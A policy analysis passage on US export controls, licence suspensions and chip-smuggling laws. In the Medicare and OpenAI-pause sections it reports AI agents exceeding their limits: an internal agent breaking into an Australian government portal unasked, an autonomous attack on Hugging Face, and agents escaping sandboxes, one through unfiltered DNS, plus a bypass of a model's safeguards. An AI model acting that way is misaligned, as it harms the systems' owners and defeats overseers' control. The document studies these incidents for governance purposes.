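No entry on the control list now names model weights. BIS can still restrict unpublished weights if they count as software or technology under the EAR. Weights are more likely to meet that test than a model that customers use online. BIS could send a developer an is-informed letter, as it did with Anthropic, add the recipient to the Entity List, or issue a temporary denial order. The EAR also forbid exports of any item for certain weapons and military-intelligence uses. Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA might support a new interim control, though no court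 has ruled on Commerce's first attempt to use it.

BIS can also act through its controls on chips. It issued a policy statement on chips used to train AI models when it abandoned the Diffusion Rule in May 2025. Its H200 rule restricts what Chinese buyers may do with model weights trained on H200s.

Most of these tools depend on who receives the weights or what they will be used for. None sets a general security standard for storing them. 4E091 did, and that was its most useful part. Under that standard, BIS could have treated a badly protected data centre as a problem before anyone broke in. Now it would have to identify a dangerous recipient or write to the developer individually. A thief who copied weights to an unlisted company in China would break American laws on hacking and trade secrets, but might not break an export rule.

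### After someone has a copy

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte. A thief could copy it in a little over two hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. Commerce sent the Anthropic letter about a day after Amazon's warning, which was very fast for a government but would have been too slow to stop such a theft.

Running the stolen copy doesn't take much equipment. A server with eight H200s has about 1.1 terabytes of chip memory, just enough to hold the model. Smugglers have moved hundreds of these servers, so chip controls are unlikely to stop an intelligence agency from using a stolen model. The controls can still stop it from running thousands of copies at once or serving millions of customers.

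No theft of a leading American developer's closed weights has become public. The best-known leak was a milder case in 2023. Meta shared the weights of its first Llama model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download. Meta could ask websites to remove the files, but it couldn't retrieve copies people had already downloaded.

A suspension can still withhold three things after a leak:

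- **Later versions.** A stolen model does not improve by itself, and leading developers release better ones several times a year.
- **Chips.** The holder needs many more of them to offer the model as a service, or to train a successor, than to run one copy.
- **Support.** A customer that received the weights legally may depend on the developer for updates, repairs and technical help.

The threat of suspension works best on approved customers, who want the next version and have reputations to protect. It does little to deter a thief who never expected any help. A suspension after a leak therefore serves mostly to slow down whoever holds the stolen model, and its value depends on how quickly that model becomes obsolete.

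### Copying a model through its answers

There is much more public evidence of distillation. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of copying American models in this way since at least late 2024. They said the companies extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, through millions of requests, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

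The companies allegedly got around bans on Chinese customers through resellers called "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. When an American company blocked one route, software switched automatically to another.

Some dates in the agencies' account are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek copied several models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But those models include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after that period and after the first releases of both R1 and V3. DeepSeek updated V3 later, which may explain some of the discrepancy. The general accusation is still credible, but the mistakes are a reason to be careful with the claim that distillation forms the "core" of these companies' development.

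The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic switched Fable off for everyone from 12 June until 1 July 2026. If the agencies are right, Moonshot must have collected the data in the three days before the shutdown or after access returned, and the suspension delayed the copying by less than three weeks. A check on users' nationality would probably not have caught a request sent through a transfer station.

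BIS could put the companies on the Entity List, but as of October 2026 it had listed none of them for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Listing would make it harder for them to buy American chips but would do little about accounts opened under other names.

For now, American developers are doing most of the work to prevent copying. Zhou reports that Anthropic has stopped users from editing a conversation's history, a technique for extracting a model's reasoning. The security agencies also recommend subtly altering answers to suspected copiers so that the answers are less useful for training. Innocent customers whose heavy use looks suspicious could then get worse answers too.

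Recent reports suggest that defences against distillation are slowing Chinese AI developers, and that withholding chips may slow them further. Two people told The Business Times that Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). One of them said that better safeguards against distillation had helped delay it, and that new American limits on overseas computing power could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

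These accounts are anonymous, and the one about Moonshot is a forecast. Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November, and says it performs as well as models about three or four times its size. If that is true, the delay to the larger model matters less. Even so, once copying has begun, a delay of several months is about what a government could realistically hope for from a suspension. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes that distillation could undercut the chip controls, since a developer that can copy abilities needs less computing power to create them. The two kinds of restriction therefore work better together than alone.

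### The Medicare portal breach

On 19 June 2026, an internal AI agent at OpenAI broke into an Australian government website without being told to. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, and it lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to reach non-public data at one Australian health agency, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

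The timeline comes from emails and messages released in parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after reviewing billions of past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, which runs the portal, keeps for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
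| 11 September | Staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability | 88 |

The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator nine days after the email. OpenAI said the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings and had created a small test file. It found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or passwords, or had kept a way to get back in.

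The direct harm was therefore small. The delay was more serious, because for almost three months the people who ran the portal did not know it had a security flaw that an outsider could use. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that Australia's procedures, designed for malicious hackers, were not built to recognise an incident of this kind.

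The breach was not an isolated case. In July, the AI platform Hugging Face detected an autonomous attack on its systems, and days later OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*).

Australia has responded with plans for domestic regulation. In November it announced an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for breaking mandatory safety rules, refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report cyber incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government accepted all 18 recommendations of the review, including one to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm. Legislation is due in 2027, and The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI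 bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that it may also bring stricter oversight of data centres.

### Do export rules cover such an event?

Existing American export rules fit the Medicare breach badly, partly because OpenAI had hardly exported anything. The agent was internal, and no public account suggests that its weights left the company's systems. Only a series of commands and a test file crossed into Australia. The EAR cover some software for breaking into computers, so BIS could perhaps argue that one of the commands was a controlled item. Even then, it would have only a weak case for restricting the model.

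The usual grounds for a suspension don't help much:

- BIS can suspend a licence without proving a violation, but there has to be a licence.
- The military-intelligence ground in the letter to Anthropic would not apply, because the Medicare breach involved no such user.
- The Entity List is for foreign parties, and OpenAI is American.
- A temporary denial order needs an imminent violation of the export rules, and hacking a website is not in itself a violation of them.

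Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA comes closest to authorizing a suspension, because it does not require wrongdoing. Commerce would have to argue that the model is an emerging technology essential to American national security and that the breach showed how dangerous it is. BIS could also write a new rule. Either would be hard to justify on these facts, but a future incident that disabled an ally's hospitals might make officials more willing to try.

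The legal ground for suspending exports is less of a problem than whether a suspension would help. If Commerce had stopped foreign customers from using OpenAI's models on 20 June, the agent could have kept working inside the company with the same internet access. A suspension would make more sense if the developer had sent weights to a foreign data centre and an AI there had escaped its operator's control. BIS could then withhold the next version until the operator fixed the fault.

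### OpenAI's pause compared with an export suspension

OpenAI itself paused training twice after its AI systems escaped. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company paused some training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a sealed environment for testing. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported that another agent escaped on 20 September because the improvements made after the Hugging Face attack were not enough.

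*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, reports that an OpenAI agent contacted a public chatbot, although it was supposed to search for information without direct access to the internet. The agent did this through DNS, the system that looks up website addresses, which OpenAI had not properly filtered. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it within another three.

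The company then paused the training and testing of its newest models, and internal work in which those models used software tools, until 1 October. It also abandoned the training run that had produced the agent. That run had already penalised attempts to escape, so repeating it with the same penalties would have given little assurance that a new agent would behave differently.

| | OpenAI's pause, September 2026 | Commerce's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 |
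|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An agent escaped its sandbox | Researchers bypassed Fable's safeguards |
| What stopped | Training, testing and internal tool use | Foreign nationals' access, and in practice everyone's |
| What continued | ChatGPT and other products for customers | Development of other models |
| Length | 11 days | 18 days |
| Who decided when to end it | OpenAI | The Commerce Secretary |

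The pause was quick and well targeted, and customers hardly noticed it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says that the company's most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A government acting from outside the company could not stop a model that quickly.

But OpenAI also judged for itself whether the fix was good enough, while its competitors were free to keep training. A company that is falling behind might end a pause early or not start one. A state suspension can bind a company that doesn't want to stop, but only if officials learn about the problem, and in the Medicare case they would have been almost three months late.

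### Should such incidents be a ground for suspension?

No government appears to have proposed making an AI's unauthorised actions abroad a ground for suspending exports. Australia's plans rely on reporting, inspections and penalties. The review agency that Rasser wants for the United States could temporarily restrict a model for its dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, but not for what an AI had done in another country.

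The best argument for such a ground is that the country where the harm happens may have little power over the developer. Australia's own review recommends encouraging AI companies to set up research and training there, partly to "maximise leverage" over them. The American government already has that leverage. If it could suspend a company's foreign sales after a serious incident, the company would have more reason to contain its agents, and allies could take their complaints to the American government.

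The case against suspending exports is stronger when the AI was an internal system, as in Australia. A suspension would cut off foreign customers who had done nothing wrong and leave the dangerous system running. It could also discourage honesty. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its own records, and a company that expected to lose its export business might search less carefully.

A narrower rule could punish late reporting instead of the incident itself. For example, the government could suspend new exports only if a developer failed to report a known breach within a few days, and lift the suspension once the developer had reported the breach and fixed its cause. OpenAI would have broken that rule, because it waited at least 29 days after recording the incident to tell anyone in Australia. The rule would also need to require developers to check what their agents have done, since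 otherwise the easiest way to comply would be to avoid looking for breaches.

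## Bills in Congress to block or suspend chip licences

The Commerce Department can suspend chip exports immediately and without proving a violation, but it can also wait, as it did for seventeen months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. Two bills in Congress would limit that discretion. The AI OVERWATCH Act would require BIS to notify Congress before licensing AI chips for China, and the SAFE Chips Act would forbid many such licences for a fixed period. A third bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would instead give BIS power over rented computing. Of the three, only the AI OVERWATCH Act is in the annual defence bill that negotiators released on 8 December 2026. By 9 December, neither chamber had held its final vote on the defence bill.

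### Which sales Congress would review

Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) in December 2025. His committee approved an expanded version by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January 2026, according to *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026). In June 2026, Mast offered a similar text as an amendment to the defence bill. That text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), sets out the procedure in the most detail.

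The June text covers data-centre AI chips going to any buyer that is located in a "country of concern" or has its headquarters or ultimate parent there. These countries are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and the Secretary of State could add other countries that are subject to an American arms embargo.

BIS could still license the H200 after notifying Congress, but it would have to refuse every licence for chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more, including Nvidia's top Blackwell chips. It would also have to refuse licences for any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 with a TPP of at least 4,800, less than a third of the H200's. Khawam explains that this second ban is meant to stop chipmakers from designing products just below a limit, as Nvidia did with the H20.

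### Thirty days to object

BIS would send the application and the proposed licence to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee at least 30 days before approving the licence. The period would be 60 days for anything submitted between 10 July and 7 September, when Congress takes its summer recess. BIS would have to name the buyer, the chips, the quantity and the conditions.

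To block the sale, both chambers would have to pass a joint resolution, which the president could veto. Overriding the veto would take a two-thirds majority in each chamber. All of this would have to happen within the 30 days. The Constitution gives a president ten days, not counting Sundays, to decide on a joint resolution, so a president who wanted the sale could use up more than a third of the 30 days by waiting to veto.

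Mast's original bill took a fast-track procedure from a 1976 arms-sales law to make it hard for opponents to block a vote on a resolution. His June text has no such procedure, so party leaders could let the 30 days run out without scheduling a vote, and a minority of senators could delay one by filibuster. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), introduced in April by the Republican Jim Banks with the Democrat Elizabeth Warren and four others, keeps the 30-day wait but drops the resolution clause.

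The requirement that BIS certify buyers might stop more sales than a vote in Congress. Under the June text, BIS must certify that the government has no information indicating that the buyer has supported, or will support, a country of concern's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities. BIS would struggle to certify this truthfully for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu or BYD, which are all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. BIS had approved 879,868 chips for China by May 2026, and 272,000 of them (about 31%) were for these four companies.

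### What would happen to existing licences

The June text would cancel every existing licence for these chips and buyers on the day it became law. BIS would then have to refuse each new application within one business day. This requirement would end 14 days after the Commerce Secretary sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", a plan for staying ahead of China in AI.

The cancellation would in effect suspend all licensed chip trade with China, even if no one had broken a licence condition. Chips that BIS had approved but companies had not yet shipped would need new licences. Chips already in Hong Kong but not yet delivered to their buyers would probably need them too, since the text also covers transfers within a country.

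Mast set no deadline for the strategy, so the Commerce Department could largely decide how long the freeze lasted. It could prolong the freeze by not writing the strategy if the administration opposed sales. If the administration wanted to resume them, the department could submit the strategy quickly and grant the first licence about 44 days later, after the 14 days and then the 30-day notice.

### The precedent of arms sales

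FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that favours tight controls, supports the bill because it would subject chips to the process Congress has used for arms sales since 1976. But Khawam reports that none of the roughly 300 resolutions of disapproval introduced under that process has blocked a sale. In 2019, for example, both chambers voted against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but President Trump vetoed the resolutions and the Senate failed to override him.

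Congress has more influence before the formal notice arrives. The State Department tells the committees about planned sales in confidence, typically 20 to 40 days beforehand. If the chair or senior minority member of a responsible committee places a "hold", the department generally does not send the formal notice until it has settled the matter with that member. This is a custom, and Mast's text would not require Commerce to follow it. If Commerce did, four legislators could each delay a chip sale, and two of them, Mast and Warren, sponsor the bill.

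A formal notice would still make planned sales harder to hide. The House committee published BIS's approvals for China only in November 2026, about six months after the last one. Under the bill, the committee would have received each one at least a month in advance.

### Which version is in the defence bill

Banks added a version of the AI OVERWATCH Act to the Senate's defence bill in July 2026. According to his summary, printed in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), it would extend the existing ban on the most advanced chips by 18 months. For less advanced chips, BIS would have to certify to Congress that a sale would not reduce American supply, violate existing controls on users and uses, or allow unauthorised remote access. Exporters must already meet similar conditions under the January H200 rule. Banks does not mention a vote to block sales or the cancellation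 of existing licences.

AIAIAI.FYI and Techkoll both report that the negotiated bill contains the AI OVERWATCH Act, but neither specifies which version. Mast's text would end all current licences for China, while the provisions Banks describes would mostly turn the present rules into law, so a president could not relax them without Congress. Techkoll adds that the chip measures target sales of Blackwell-class chips, which fits either version. It also mentions concern that Congress might tie the defence bill to a temporary spending measure, which could raise the risk of a government shutdown.

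A measure included in a draft defence bill can still be dropped from the final version. The GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones, passed the Senate in 2025. Negotiators then dropped it from that year's final defence bill after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia, according to Khawam.

### A fixed ban, or no sale without a vote

Pete Ricketts, the Nebraska Republican who later pressed for Megaspeed's listing, introduced the SAFE Chips Act with the Democrat Chris Coons and four other senators on 4 December 2025. The Office of Senator Pete Ricketts (2025) says the bill would make the Commerce Secretary refuse licences for advanced chips to adversary countries for at least 30 months. The Jerusalem Post reported that the ban would cover chips more powerful than those buyers in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea could already get. That threshold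 would have kept the H200 out of China when Ricketts introduced the bill.

After 30 months, Commerce could change the technical limits but would have to brief Congress a month before any change took effect. If Congress had passed the bill in December 2026, the ban would have lasted until June 2029, five months into the next presidency. The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee the day it was introduced, and wtfvote.us' *SAFE Chips Act of 2025* lists no action since. The SAFE Chips Act is not among the three export control bills reportedly in the defence bill: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act, which covers chipmaking equipment.

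Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, went further in a House bill of August 2025. According to congress.wiki's summary, it would bar exports of advanced AI chips to China unless Commerce approved the shipment after a security review and Congress then passed a joint resolution allowing it, with narrow exceptions such as humanitarian uses. Mast's bill, by contrast, lets a sale go ahead if Congress does nothing. Since Congress rarely passes anything about a single shipment, Krishnamoorthi's bill would be close to a permanent ban. It is not among the export control bills reported to be in the defence bill either.

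### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to the activities that ECRA lets BIS control, so BIS could require a licence before a foreign customer used controlled chips over the internet. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it is not among the export control bills reported to be in the defence bill.

BIS's November 2026 rule does part of this by controlling chips according to which customers a data centre will serve. But it applies only when someone exports or transfers a chip. A sale from Nvidia to a data centre in Virginia is neither an export nor a transfer, so the rule probably does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips there. Under the bill, BIS could require a licence for the rental itself, wherever the American-controlled chips were.

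The bill would also make suspensions more effective after chips have been delivered. If a data centre's operator needed a licence to serve a Chinese customer, BIS could suspend that licence and make any further access illegal, instead of only blocking the operator's next chip order. This would work on American cloud companies and on foreign ones that wanted to keep buying American chips, but an operator already hiding its customers would probably continue to do so.

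The bill is some evidence that BIS lacks general power over remote access, as several lawyers argued during the Anthropic dispute. Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar took a similar view when they introduced the Cloud Security Act in June 2026, arguing that existing controls did not adequately cover rented chips, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Their bill would only let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce. Even after the November rule, Senator Tom Cotton asked the Treasury Secretary on 8 December to stop companies linked to China's military from using American computing remotely, Targeted News Service reported.

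### If 2,000 chips went missing

Suppose a data centre in Malaysia has a licence for 10,000 H200s, but an inspector finds only 8,000. At $40,000 each, including a share of the server, the 2,000 missing chips would be worth about $80 million. Their combined computing power would be more than two and a half times the level at which the November rule requires a licence to serve Chinese customers. The table shows what each measure would require in this case, using Mast's June text for the AI OVERWATCH Act.

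| Measure | Who must act | By when | Discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present law | Nobody; BIS may suspend the licence | No deadline | BIS decides |
| AI OVERWATCH Act, Malaysian-owned data centre | Nobody; the act does not cover this buyer | No deadline | BIS decides, as now |
| AI OVERWATCH Act, Chinese-owned data centre | BIS must notify Congress and make its certifications before granting another licence | At least 30 days before approval | BIS decides whether to suspend the current licence; Congress may block a new one |
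| SAFE Chips Act | Nobody; Malaysia is not one of the adversary countries | No deadline | BIS decides, as now |
| Krishnamoorthi's bill | Nobody; it concerns shipments to China | No deadline | BIS decides, as now |
| Remote Access Security Act | Nobody; BIS could also stop the operator from serving foreign customers remotely | No deadline | BIS decides |
| Chip Security Act, original text | The exporter must report credible information that the chips have moved | Promptly | BIS decides what to do next |

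None of these measures would require BIS to suspend exports or licences because chips had gone missing. The bills mostly restrict the granting of licences for China, while the smuggling cases of 2025 and 2026 mostly involved buyers who presented themselves as American or South-East Asian.

If the data centre belonged to a Chinese company, the AI OVERWATCH Act would come closest to blocking or suspending its licences. Before granting another licence, BIS would have to certify that it had "verifiable and enforceable mechanisms" to keep the buyer from helping China's military. That certification would be difficult to justify with 2,000 chips missing. But the operator could keep receiving chips under its current licence unless BIS chose to stop the shipments.

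Mast's text would exempt "trusted" American companies from the usual licence requirements outside the embargoed countries, Hong Kong and Macau, provided that they met security standards and passed annual audits or made annual attestations. If an exempt American cloud company owned the data centre, BIS would have no licence to suspend. It could write rules for withdrawing a company's trusted status, but the text would not require it to withdraw that status after a loss.

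### Should missing chips stop exports automatically?

A law could require BIS to stop shipments within, say, ten days of finding that a buyer could not account for a set number of chips. Debate over the existing bills has mostly been about bans and congressional review, but many of the arguments also apply to such an automatic trigger.

One reason to want a trigger is speed. Ricketts wanted Commerce to explain its delay over Megaspeed, and a deadline would have forced it to decide sooner. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Khawam quotes, wants to ban all AI chip exports to China because he thinks no permissive policy can be enforced. Such a ban needs no trigger for direct sales to China, but smugglers could still route chips through other countries.

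Supporters also want a rule that lobbyists cannot easily undo. Days before Mast's committee voted, about a dozen conservative influencers attacked his bill in similar posts, two of which contained the same typing error. Mast accused Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of being behind "paid minions". Nobody has shown who, if anyone, paid for the posts, and Nvidia has not confirmed any connection. The White House's part in removing the GAIN AI Act is better evidence that lobbying affects chip policy. It also shows that companies can lobby against a strict rule before it becomes law, though after that they would have to persuade Congress to change it.

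David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, objected to Congress limiting the president's authority, replying "Correct" to a post that called Mast's bill an assault on it. The objection is weak as a constitutional argument, because the Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce and BIS acts under authority that Congress delegated. It is stronger as a diplomatic argument, because a president who must suspend exports to a friendly country cannot offer it time to find the chips in return for access to its warehouses. BIS needs that kind of help in Malaysia and Singapore. But a mandatory suspension would also let the president truthfully tell a foreign government that the law left him no choice.

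Chipmakers and their allies mainly fear losing business. Huang opposed the AI OVERWATCH Act, and a news report reposted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) found significant opposition in the technology industry to all three export bills in the Senate's defence bill. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Todd Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman, argues for leaving such measures out of the defence bill to avoid harming the American chip industry. There is some historical support for the objection that export laws are rigid. Worried about technology reaching China, Congress moved commercial satellites to the stricter arms-export regime in its defence bill for 1999 and did not let the executive move them back until 2013.

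The hardest problem for an automatic rule is the lack of good evidence that chips were diverted. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security found that the H200 rule's certifications face "significant verification challenges", because buyers can redirect chips once they are inside China. A law that required proof of diversion would seldom apply, since investigators can rarely follow the chips. If missing chips were enough, the law would also apply to operators who keep poor records or have sent machines away for repair.

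Officials could also avoid a required suspension by not making the finding that triggers it. American law cuts off certain aid to a country after a military coup, but in 2013 the Obama administration declined to decide whether one had taken place in Egypt. A chip law would be harder to avoid if the trigger were a measurable event, such as an operator failing to show the chips within ten days of a written request. The suspension could cover only that operator's undelivered chips and end when an independent audit had accounted for those already delivered. In the Malaysian example, an honest operator with bad paperwork might go without deliveries for a few weeks, while a smuggler would not receive the next shipment.

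## Suspension rules in other countries and under trade law

An American suspension can stop further shipments, but it doesn't let American officials search a warehouse in Johor or freeze a bank account in Singapore. The Malaysian and Singaporean governments can do both, under laws that differ from the EAR in who decides and what officials must show. The European Union and the United Kingdom can also stop exports they have already approved. All these governments, including the American one, belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules generally forbid export restrictions but make an exception for security.

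### The European Union

The EU has a single law on goods with civil and military uses, but its 27 national governments issue the licences. Under Article 16 of that law, *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), the authority that granted a licence may later annul, suspend, modify or revoke it. Article 16 sets no separate test for suspension, so officials rely on the considerations that apply to any licence, including national security policy, the intended end use and the risk of diversion. Like BIS, they can act without proving a violation.

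Under Ireland's *Control of Exports Act 2023*, the minister may suspend a licence if this appears necessary after considering certain reports and notices, or a request from the licence holder.

A government that suspends a licence must notify the other member states and the European Commission and share the relevant information. When the suspension ends, it must send them its final assessment. An exporter stopped in one country might try another, so before granting a licence, each authority must check whether another member state has refused an essentially identical transaction, and consult that state if so. The authority may still approve the export, but it must explain why.

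A second member state can also delay exports that the first has licensed. Suppose Germany licenses a shipment that leaves through Rotterdam. The Dutch authorities may hold it if they suspect that Germany lacked relevant information or that circumstances have materially changed. They must consult Germany at once, and Germany normally has ten working days to respond, or up to 30 in exceptional cases. Only Germany can cancel the export, and the Dutch must release the goods if Germany keeps the licence in force or doesn't reply in time.

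Europe designs few leading AI chips, so its governments' powers to suspend or revoke export licences matter more for chipmaking machines. The Dutch company ASML announced on 1 January 2024 that the Dutch government had partly revoked a licence to ship two types of these machines, which affected a small number of customers in China. The revocation reportedly followed American pressure, and nobody had publicly accused those customers of diverting anything.

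### The United Kingdom

Britain's export rules for dual-use goods began as a copy of the EU's, and the wording is still close. Under *The Export Control (Amendment) (EU Exit) Regulations 2022* (2022), the Secretary of State may "annul, suspend, modify or revoke" an export licence for these goods. Britain no longer has to notify EU governments when it does so, although the EU regulation still applies in Northern Ireland.

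UK ministers assess export licences against eight criteria, issued as guidance under the Export Control Act 2002 in a statement published by Parliament. Criterion Seven, reproduced in Strong & Herd's *Notice to Exporters*, concerns the risk of diversion "to an undesirable end-user or for an undesirable end-use". The word "undesirable" gives ministers more discretion than "unauthorised" would. Proelium Law's *How the ECJU Approaches Export Licensing Criteria* attributes about 200 licensing decisions to this criterion and gives the Russian armed forces as an example of an undesirable user.

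The best-known recent British suspension came in September 2024, when the government suspended 30 licences for exports to Israel because of concerns about international humanitarian law rather than security.

British courts can examine the reasoning behind export-control decisions more closely than American ones can. In 2019 the Court of Appeal ruled that ministers had acted irrationally in licensing arms exports to Saudi Arabia, because they had not assessed whether the Saudi-led coalition had already broken humanitarian law in Yemen. For about a year afterwards, the government granted no new licences for arms that might be used there. However, the High Court deferred much more to the government in June 2025, when it rejected a challenge to the export of fighter-jet parts that might reach Israel. A British chip exporter could at least ask a judge to review a suspension for irrationality,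 which ECRA generally prevents in the United States.

### Malaysia's permit requirement

Malaysia's legal control on AI chips is narrower than the one it announced. On 14 July 2025, its trade ministry (MITI) declared in *Malaysia Regulates Trade of US AI Chips* (2025) that all exports, transhipments and transits of high-performance American AI chips now needed a permit. The legal text, MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025), requires 30 days' notice only in certain circumstances, which depend on what the exporter knows or has reason to suspect.

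*Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), by the law firm Rahmat Lim, explains the gap in Malaysia's directive. On a plain reading, an exporter must notify the ministry only if it knows or has reasonable grounds to suspect that the chips may support weapons of mass destruction, or dealings with people involved in such weapons. A trader sending servers to a Chinese online retailer would probably have no such suspicion and could argue that the directive did not apply, even though American officials might call the shipment diversion.

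When an exporter gives notice, the ministry decides whether the shipment needs a permit. According to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*, a permit application must include a re-export licence from the country where the chips originated. If BIS suspended that licence, the exporter would lack a document required for the Malaysian permit. The directive largely copies the American technical definitions of AI chips but covers chips from any country.

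An individual who deliberately breaks the notice rule faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to 10 million ringgit, or both. Someone who breaks it unknowingly still faces up to five years in prison, whereas ECRA makes only wilful violations a crime.

Malaysia's control was still in force in July 2026, when the country reported it to the WTO as a "non-automatic" licensing requirement (WTO, *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)*, 2026). But Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips, and data centres do not have to disclose who uses them, according to Teoh's *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (2026). People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves Chinese customers.

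On 1 December 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked Washington for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips. He asked parliament how the country could enforce the rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips", according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). BIS may not have a complete list either, since most of these sales needed no American licence until November. Nvidia and the server makers probably have better records than either government.

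Malaysia has also acted against the seven companies that BIS put on the Entity List in the Megaspeed case. The Star's *Malaysia tells data centres to cut off firms on US blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would "advise" operators not to host them, lease them space or provide them with services. The News International later described this as an order. The difference matters because an operator that ignored advice might face no penalty. The public accounts do not identify a law that would make the instruction binding.

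The American listing could not stop Megaspeed's existing machines, but Malaysia can if operators comply, because the machines need a building, electricity and a network connection. But Malaysia's cooperation has limits. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said on 1 December that his government would not accept conditions preventing Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia.

### Singapore's fraud prosecutions

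Singapore does not enforce other countries' "unilateral" export controls, according to its Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). It does prosecute people who lie to obtain AI chips.

Singapore police began investigating 22 people and companies in February 2025 (Singapore Police Force, *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud*, 2026). The next month, prosecutors told a court that the server fraud case involved transactions worth $390 million (Reuters, *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions*, 2025).

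The main charges concern the Aperia group of companies. Prosecutors allege that between November 2023 and February 2025 three of its officers falsely told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. A fourth defendant, Li Ming, allegedly lied to Supermicro on behalf of another company. Each fraud charge carries up to 20 years in prison, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026).

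The police also barred the disposal of a house worth about S$55 million and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts. Aperia's former chief executive, Alan Wei, allegedly bought the house partly with S$38 million in criminal proceeds.

On 13 November 2026 prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, over 917 servers that two companies had bought from Aperia in 41 transactions, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). If each server held eight chips, the total would be about 7,300. CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) reports that the 41 charges against Shi concern alleged money laundering by the two companies. Prosecutors have now charged five people and six companies.

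Wei and the three Aperia companies are contesting all the charges. *Nvidia chips case* (Alkhatib, 2026) reports that their lawyers want the authorities to consider "regulatory flux" and the need to comply with rules in several countries. These difficulties might explain why a trader was unsure which exports the United States allowed, but they are a weaker answer to a fraud charge, which depends on whether the trader lied about the end user.

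To prove the fraud charges, Singapore does not have to show where the chips ended up, which is the biggest problem facing American prosecutors. If Aperia was never going to use the servers, its alleged statements were false whether the servers stayed in Malaysia or went on to China. In March 2025 the home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, could say only that the servers had gone to Malaysia, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference with Mr K Shanmugam*.

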